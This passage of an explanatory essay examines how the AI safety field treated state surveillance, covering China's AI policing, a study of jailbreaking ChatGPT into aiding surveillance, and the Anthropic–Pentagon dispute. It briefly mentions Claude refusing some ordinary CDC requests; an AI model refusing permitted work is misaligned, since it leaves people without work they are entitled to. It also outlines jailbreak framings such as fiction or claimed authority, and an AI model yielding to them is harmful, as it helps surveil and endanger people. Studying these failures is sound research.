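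Some of the criticism also comes from inside the field. On this view, effective altruists think well about the distant future of AI but tend to treat the next twenty years of politics as less relevant. They need to use history to think better about society and politics, because the field now influences governments and can do serious damage if it misunderstands them.

The same line of thought distinguishes two fears about AI. Some people fear anarchy, such as a small group of terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, and want central control, while others fear concentrated power and want to spread control more widely. To someone who mainly fears anarchy, better government surveillance can look like part of the solution, as it did in Bostrom's paper. That person could know surveillance technology well and still not think of it as a danger. One proposed remedy is to give any powerful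 regulator of AI strong checks and balances, as a constitution does for a government.

### How far away was Xinjiang?

The field's best-known institutions were in Britain and the United States, and people working in China took almost no part in its early activities. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, gives some figures.

| Activity | People | At Chinese institutions |
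|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, 2017 | More than 150 | 1 |
| AI safety research funded by the Future of Life Institute | 37 | None |
| AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons | 3,462 | 3 |

The one person at Asilomar was Andrew Ng, who then worked for the Chinese company Baidu. All three signatories were at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The table counts people by where they worked, so it omits Chinese researchers at foreign universities.

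This distance could explain why nobody in the field reported on IJOP in 2016, when most of the evidence was in Chinese. It can't explain much after February 2018, because Human Rights Watch, Citizen Lab, IPVM and the Carnegie Endowment were all North American groups that published in English. A researcher in Oxford or Berkeley could learn that police software was selecting people for detention without reading Chinese or having a contact in China.

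Distance also doesn't explain why the safety field paid little attention to surveillance closer to home. The London police were using face recognition about an hour from Oxford, and American cities were buying software to predict crime, yet the field's research plans contained little about government surveillance anywhere.

American AI researchers more broadly were discussing the Chinese case by 2019. In May of that year, The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* reported on a dispute over working with Chinese colleagues. The concerns included surveillance and censorship. Some universities had closer ties to Chinese surveillance than their researchers may have realised. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) describes two laboratories that had written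 roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, including some at MIT, Stanford and Oxford. The foundation calls both laboratories part of China's surveillance apparatus. These collaborations make it harder to describe Chinese AI research as remote, though they don't establish that the papers were about surveillance or that any safety researchers worked on them.

The field's distance from China may have limited its understanding of Chinese politics more than its access to facts. In April 2023, some people concerned about AI risk took a Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a disarmament treaty. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post on LessWrong, replied that none of them understood China well and that the guideline was a public relations statement. It mentioned that Yudkowsky had expressed hope that China would support a pause in AI development.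 The post is one person's opinion, but judging a government's intentions takes more expertise than reading a report about its police.

### Would people from affected communities have chosen differently?

If the field had included more people whose relatives were in the camps, surveillance would presumably have come up more often. It is harder to say whether they would have changed the field's priorities, because hardly anyone was in a position to try.

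The Uyghur advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) wants governments to restrict technologies used for mass surveillance and close gaps in their export controls, which it says have failed to cover areas such as cloud computing and digital services. These demands concern trade and law rather than technical research. People with similar views might have pushed the safety field into policy work several years earlier, but we can't infer from an advocacy group's report what a Uyghur machine learning researcher would have chosen to study.

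The idea got one small test in 2023, when a Chinese machine learning practitioner asked the EA Forum about totalitarian governments. Shlegeris took the danger seriously but still treated AI takeover as more important. But a stranger on a web forum has much less influence than a colleague or a member of a grant committee, so more people with the same background might still have made a difference.

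Recruiting more researchers who worked in China might have achieved little, because criticising the police would have been dangerous for them. The Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) says the authorities have systematically silenced journalists, human-rights lawyers and others who challenge the harms of AI.

The term "AI safety" can mean something different in China. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions for testing AI models, which their sellers marketed as a supplement to a new Chinese safety standard. One question tests whether a model is aware that advocating for human rights can threaten state power. Under a test like that, a model that spoke up for detainees in Xinjiang could be judged unsafe.

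Western writing on the subject also changes when it is translated into Chinese. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that one translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". A financial news provider translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, but dropped the paragraph that named the party as a threat. It kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. These changes may well have been self-censorship, and a researcher working in Beijing would have had similar reasons to be careful. Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents living abroad would have been freer to raise the subject.

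### What people at Oxford knew in 2018

The best evidence that the field was not simply blind to state surveillance is Ding's report, which he wrote while working at the Future of Humanity Institute. He translated many of his sources from Chinese and published the report in March 2018, one month after Human Rights Watch described IJOP in English. One of the report's four topics on the consequences of China's AI strategy is "social governance", which includes how the state manages its citizens.

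Ding reports that the Chinese government's national AI plan of July 2017 called AI "irreplaceable" for maintaining social stability. Local authorities were already introducing it into courts, medical care and public security. He advises readers to watch both growing concerns about privacy and the willingness of private companies to take part in social credit systems, which record people's conduct and reward or punish it.

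He thanks Dafoe and Garfinkel for comments and input, and also thanks Helen Toner, Miles Brundage and Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who was then at Open Philanthropy. So by the spring of 2018, people at one of the field's leading institutes and at its main funder were familiar with work on how the Chinese state was using AI at home.

They mainly noticed a question of power between countries. Much of Ding's report is about how strong China was in AI and how it might catch up with the United States. On his index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. He also identified economic benefit as the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI.

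His treatment of data shows the difference in perspective. The index treats access to data as one of four sources of national strength, measured by the number of mobile phone users, and it was the only one on which China was ahead of the United States. Police in Xinjiang also used data from people's phones to decide whom to question or detain. Data can be both a national strength and a policing tool, and Beraja and colleagues later found a connection between the two, since police contracts helped Chinese companies develop more software. But a reader interested in which country would lead in AI could learn a lot about Chinese data without thinking much about the people it came from.

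Ding's work also reached people outside AI governance. He discussed China's AI plans in *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast, whose listeners probably included technical researchers. The Italian newspaper il manifesto global interviewed him about growing state security in China. Bostrom, who thanked Ding in his 2019 paper, worked at the same institute as Ding.

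Newcomers would not automatically have picked up this knowledge. Campos and Schiff describe how the field set up its own online courses, forums and training programmes because universities did not yet teach the subject. In one programme, mentors taught young researchers AI safety skills over six months. Students who entered the field this way learned which problems mattered from people who had already decided which ones to work on.

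## Do safety tests and company rules cover surveillance by governments?

IJOP could be mistaken for an ordinary police database, but surveillance that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, uses technology that safety researchers study every day. The companies that sell these models also have rules about how customers may use them.

### What language models add

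Older surveillance software was good at matching and counting. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) mentions SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that used data on 55 million people's communications to estimate how likely each person was to have links to terrorism. It worked from metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, and didn't need to interpret what anyone had said.

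Understanding the messages used to require human analysts. If a million people each send 40 messages a day and an analyst can read 500 an hour, reading them all would take 10,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A language model can read the same messages with hardly any staff. It can also translate them, match a nickname in one record to a full name in another, and write a summary of each person for an officer.

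A model that reads everything will still flag many harmless people if real threats are rare. But it may also reduce the work of following up, because it can search each flagged person's records more deeply before an officer has to visit anyone. This somewhat weakens the argument that false alarms would overwhelm the police, but only if the model's second check is more accurate than its first.

### Chinese police, prosecutors and laboratories

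The most detailed account of governments using language models this way is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. It covers changes in China between 2023 and 2025 and draws on procurement notices, police announcements, state media, company filings and job advertisements. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the work.

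Their clearest evidence of intent is a national laboratory that China's Ministry of Education set up in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its main research areas is using those models to analyse public opinion in minority communities, which its website describes as vital to national stability. The state pays for this partly because China's roughly 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are too few customers to interest commercial developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek's models, for example, handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. In 2025 companies were still advertising for human censors who could read the two languages, so the software evidently hadn't replaced them yet.

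There is less evidence on ordinary policing. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Hangzhou announced that its "City Brain", a platform that merges data from across the city, was using R1 to help process data. The police in one county of Gansu province claimed that their own DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. But Shanghai's Pudong district, whose City Brain reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, had not announced any use of language models. The AI that Ryan and colleagues could document there was mostly of the older kind. For example, a 2023 tender for one town in the district required software that would detect crowds gathering and raise an alarm.

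Prosecutors in Shanghai seem to have gone further. The city began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in 2025. The system can recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against its advice has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Officials in Xinjiang at least had the job of checking IJOP's lists, but in Shanghai the system is also used to check prosecutors' decisions. It probably works alongside an older case-handling system that defence lawyers can't examine.

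Ryan and colleagues warn that police forces and their suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the claims in the report may be marketing or propaganda. They did not try to check the claims in detail. They think generative AI (systems that produce text or images instead of only sorting them) is still at an early stage in the city platforms. Their report is therefore good evidence of what Chinese officials want and what they have bought or funded, but weaker evidence of what the software can do.

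Some evidence also comes from American companies whose products people have misused. According to Hussain, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, which it attributed to China, for using ChatGPT to debug a tool that monitored social media for human-rights demonstrations. The operators had also used ChatGPT to analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights and to write sales pitches, which described passing the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad.

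OpenAI's bans show that a developer can catch such users, but they only cut off access to ChatGPT. Anyone who had already debugged the tool could keep running it. OpenAI also gave little detail on whether its automatic safeguards had worked, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar accounts it missed.

### Safe for whom?

When ASPI published the report, three of its staff complained in The Strategist, the institute's commentary site, that Silicon Valley's idea of "AI safety" left out abuse by governments. They said the term covered things like a chatbot encouraging someone to commit a crime or harm themselves. They wanted democracies to make human rights and civil liberties a key part of AI safety, and to restrict exports of surveillance technology.

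Ryan and colleagues' complaint is fairer as a criticism of companies than of governments. They explain that President Biden's 2023 order on AI combined safety testing with civil-rights safeguards, and that the European Union's AI Act treats fundamental rights and safety as part of the same subject. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, and his own order dropped the civil-rights protections. So parts of what ASPI was asking for had already been American policy for a little over a year.

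Under a 2025 national standard in China, developers must test a model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Chinese rules also forbid models from inciting subversion of state power, and a safety test there may mark a model down for defending human rights. More testing therefore does not necessarily protect people better, because the protection depends on what is tested.

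Western developers can address surveillance in two kinds of document. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. A frontier safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and describes what the developer will do if it finds them.

A framework makes most sense for an ability that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon. Surveillance is an awkward fit because it relies on the ability to read and summarise thousands of documents, which is much of what ordinary customers pay for. A reading test would not show whose documents the model will read. A developer could test for something narrower, such as whether the model can identify an anonymous writer. But the danger of most surveillance work depends on who uses the model and on whom, so a rule for customers seems more natural than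 a limit on capability. Enforcing such a rule, however, requires somebody to know what the customer is doing.

Outside researchers instead test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Hussain explains that HarmBench and AgentHarm, two widely used sets of test requests, cover unsafe behaviour in general and don't treat surveillance as a separate subject. A newer set, SocialHarmBench, has 585 requests relating to 34 countries and includes surveillance among its seven political and social topics. But it excludes any request that could plausibly be innocent, and a lot of surveillance begins with requests that sound innocent, like asking how to connect a network of cameras.

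### Asking ChatGPT for help

Hussain's October 2026 study included such requests. It used 110 requests in seven categories, based on earlier research on language-model risks and on reports of real surveillance systems. Half were in plain language, and half used jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction or claiming official authority. Hussain sent the final requests to ChatGPT's public website in May 2026, each in a new session without logging in.

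One person checked every answer for substantive help, any mention of a legal or ethical concern, a suggestion of a more private or lawful alternative, and a refusal that still supplied something harmful. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 percent) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73 percent). When the 22 plain requests that had failed were resubmitted with a short jailbreak phrase in front, eight of them succeeded.

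| Category | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined, such as cameras with social scoring | 12 | 11 |
| Planning cameras, sensors and other equipment | 15 | 12 |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 12 |
| Inferring private facts, such as health or immigration status | 16 | 11 |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 11 |
| Planning automated monitoring | 15 | 8 |
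| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 |

The counts of successful requests are calculated from the study's percentages. ChatGPT was most helpful with requests that combined several methods, although these were for some of the most intrusive systems in the study. Hussain concludes that the model failed to account for how much more dangerous harmless-looking parts become when combined. That category had only 12 requests, so this is only tentative evidence.

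The warnings also offered little protection. Of the 40 jailbreaks that worked, 35 produced answers that didn't mention law or ethics or suggest an alternative. A few answers contained a refusal but still supplied code for a narrower version of the request. Two automatic scoring programs that other researchers use rated these answers as harmless or nearly so. A developer that uses such programs to count refusals could miss them.

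Hussain built the set of requests by trial and error against ChatGPT itself, keeping jailbreak styles that worked, and says the rates describe only this set. The headline figure therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT helps with two thirds of surveillance requests in general. The plain requests and the jailbreaks also described different scenarios, so the gap between 60 and 73 percent doesn't show how much the jailbreaks helped. That gap amounts to seven requests and could easily be chance.

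The scoring may also be a little harsh, and its yes-or-no format doesn't separate mild answers from serious ones. In one answer the study presents as harmful, ChatGPT described how a non-democratic government could combine surveillance, targeted messaging and predictive policing to weaken a protest movement. A political scientist might write much the same in a newspaper. Other answers were more worrying, including a technical plan for hidden microphones in an apartment building and working code to match names to a list of phone numbers.

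One person did the main scoring, though two language models rated the same answers and agreed with that person between 84.5 and 95.5 percent of the time. OpenAI's website doesn't show exactly which model is answering, so nobody can repeat the test precisely. Hussain didn't compare the answers with what a user could find through a web search, and accepts that much of the information is probably available elsewhere. A state with its own engineers would gain little from a one-paragraph plan, but a poorer government or a small police department might gain more, since the model gathers scattered information and answers follow-up questions.

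The study also tests only whether ChatGPT will help somebody build a surveillance system. It doesn't test whether a model would do the surveillance itself, for example by reading a city's messages and listing the mayor's critics, which is the new capability language models offer a government. A customer like an army would also probably not use the public ChatGPT website.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

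The argument over that kind of use escalated in the United States in early 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had special versions, called Claude Gov, from March 2025. The usage policy for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

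For a while the department accepted this. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new military platform, and the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

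In a long essay in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He also wanted a hard line against abuses within democracies. Ten years earlier, he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt only with accidents. By 2026, others in the safety field also saw governments as a possible source of danger and were writing about AI-enabled coups.

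In his emails to the department, he made two arguments about surveillance. The first was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could link records that an agency may lawfully hold one at a time into a file on everybody. The second was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In this argument surveillance is an accident, the kind of danger the safety field was used to. It is also the weaker argument, because better engineering would fix the problem and leave the government with a more capable surveillance tool.

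Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

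Hegseth's side has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't easily base its plans on software whose maker might object to a lawful operation. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The statement that mass surveillance is already illegal is less persuasive. If the department was sure of that, a promise not to do it would have restricted it very little, though it would have created a precedent for letting a supplier set terms. And if the law leaves gaps, as Amodei thought, "all lawful uses" would include any mass surveillance the law doesn't prohibit.

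Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work.

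Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. They came to opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What the law covers | Risk that an "adversary" will compromise a security system | Risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product |
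| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all its claims | For the department, by two votes to one |
| Consequence | Blocks the broader measures against Anthropic | Lets the department exclude Claude from its own contracts |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was running on a national security system. The judge also noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic while calling the company a danger.

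According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. The majority therefore thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might design Claude to refuse work that a contract allowed.

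Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it, because the appeals court was applying a law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Both cases were about how far the government may go in punishing or excluding a company that won't permit a particular use of Claude for surveillance, not whether that use would be legal.

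The case is still open. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court decides, the department may keep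 Claude out of its own contracts.

### What a contract term can prevent

While Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was in force, the company could not technically enforce it or directly see how the department was using Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitoring could not stop anything. If the department had broken the rule, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak or a newspaper.

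A promise can still restrain an organisation that takes its contracts seriously. Military lawyers read them, and a written term gives officials something to point to when they think an order goes too far, and gives the supplier grounds to leave. In this case, the argument over the term drew public attention to a question that might otherwise have stayed inside the department. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did the American Civil Liberties Union.

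The term covered only Americans, so it would not have protected someone abroad whose messages the department wanted to read. It also covered only one supplier's product. Google worked with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, until protests by Google staff helped to end the contract in 2019, but the project continued without the company. According to investigations that Hussain cites, by 2026 the project's software included a language model that searched and summarised intelligence reports.

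Training a model to refuse is a stronger limit, because it works even when the developer can't see what the user is doing, but it is also clumsier. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, found that the ordinary version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix this. The appeals court's ruling adds a legal difficulty. Anthropic couldn't enforce a limit that existed only on paper, but the Pentagon called the company a risk partly because of the limits it could build into Claude. Unless the full court disagrees, a developer that makes its rules hard to break may have more trouble selling to the Pentagon.

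OpenAI tried a different arrangement in its agreement to supply models for classified work. According to Hussain, the contract sets red lines, including one against mass domestic surveillance, and requires the models to run only in the cloud. That could give OpenAI more control than handing over a copy would, since it might be able to update its safeguards or withdraw the service. How much control it has depends on what it can see inside a classified system.

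Safety tests and company rules don't restrain a government that can use a model without the company's permission. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1 and run it on their own computers, so a police force in Gansu could use it without agreeing to an American company's terms. Training a model to follow its operator's instructions faithfully also doesn't protect people when the operator is the government surveilling them.

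The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court but doubts that such contracts should set the limits on surveillance. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects that a few powerful people at the military and an AI company are deciding how much surveillance everyone else will live under, and blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. A law would bind every agency and supplier, and it would still apply if Anthropic changed its mind. It would also need courts and inspectors who could find out how an agency had used a model, which Anthropic could not do for its own product.
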